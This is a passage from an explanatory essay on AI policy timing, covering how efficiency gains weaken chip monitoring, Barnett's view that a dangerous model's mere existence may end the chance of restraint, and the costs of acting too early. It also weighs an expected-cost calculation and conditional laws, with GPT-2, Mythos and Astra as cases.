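If better training methods cut the computing power a training run needs by a factor of 10,000, a single chip could in principle do a run that now takes 10,000 chips. No government could monitor every chip of that kind. A ban would therefore have to restrict research into such methods, or governments would have to keep lowering the size of the runs they allow.

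The mere existence of a dangerous model could also make restraint impossible. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove this to a rival, which would then have a reason to keep its own. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. Restraint may therefore become impossible before any model can do great harm by itself, and governments may not recognise when this happens.

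If Barnett is right, reports about finished models come too late. Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, finishes a model in January that can automate most AI research and tells California about it in its April summary. Even if every major government banned such models that day, this one would have existed for three months. Officials would have needed to know about Larch's plans before training began. Amodei's November proposal for a risk assessment at the start of training would help, but developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

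Barnett probably overstates how final the existence of a dangerous model is. A single copy in a guarded data centre is a much smaller problem than one that anybody can download, and its government could still limit who uses it. Convincing a rival state that the limits were real would be harder. The definition of danger is also so broad that some current models might meet it, since developers already use them to speed up AI research. Either the point of no return has partly passed, or the definition includes models that governments can tolerate. The argument about efficiency is stronger, because training methods will keep improving even if every developer guards its models perfectly.

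### The cost of acting too early

Governments that act before the evidence is clear may restrict the wrong thing, and people may not believe the next warning. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it could write convincing fake news. Much of the industry "rolled its eyes", according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

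Officials still believed Anthropic about Mythos seven years after OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, and the Treasury Secretary called in finance leaders within three days. Anthropic could point to thousands of software flaws, whereas OpenAI had warned mainly about what people might do with GPT-2. An unnecessary law would probably damage trust more than an unnecessary delay by one company, because it would burden many more people.

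The choice between acting early and waiting depends on how likely and how costly each mistake is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will turn out to need severe restrictions, and a 30% chance that governments will lose the ability to impose them before this becomes clear. If that loss would cost 100 when the restrictions were needed, the expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.

Acting early is wasted in the 90% of cases where AI doesn't need severe restrictions. If early restrictions cause a loss of 2, the expected waste is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so governments should act early. If a false alarm also caused a loss of 2 by making later warnings less credible, the expected waste would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and governments should wait. This calculation assumes that early action always works, so it overstates the value of acting early.

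People who expect human extinction will rate the harm of acting too late far above 100, so almost any early restriction will seem worthwhile to them. Sceptics can reply that the same reasoning would justify banning anything with a tiny chance of ending the world. The calculation is more helpful for choosing between measures. A register of AI chips might rate 0.1 for harm on this scale, and few people would feel deceived if governments never needed it. A long halt to training would do far more harm and, if it proved unnecessary, much more damage to the credibility of later warnings. Barnett also recommends starting with steps that impose relatively little burden today and keep stricter ones possible.

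Legislators could also pass a strict law now that takes effect only when a model reaches a specified level of danger. They wouldn't have to start the debate after an alarming disclosure, and developers would know what to expect. But a model could pass that level unnoticed if tests stop detecting improvements, as Anthropic's did with Model 2. To prevent this, the law could also apply whenever a developer can't show that its model is below the specified level. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework. Such a law would delay some harmless models, but it would give developers a strong reason to build better tests.
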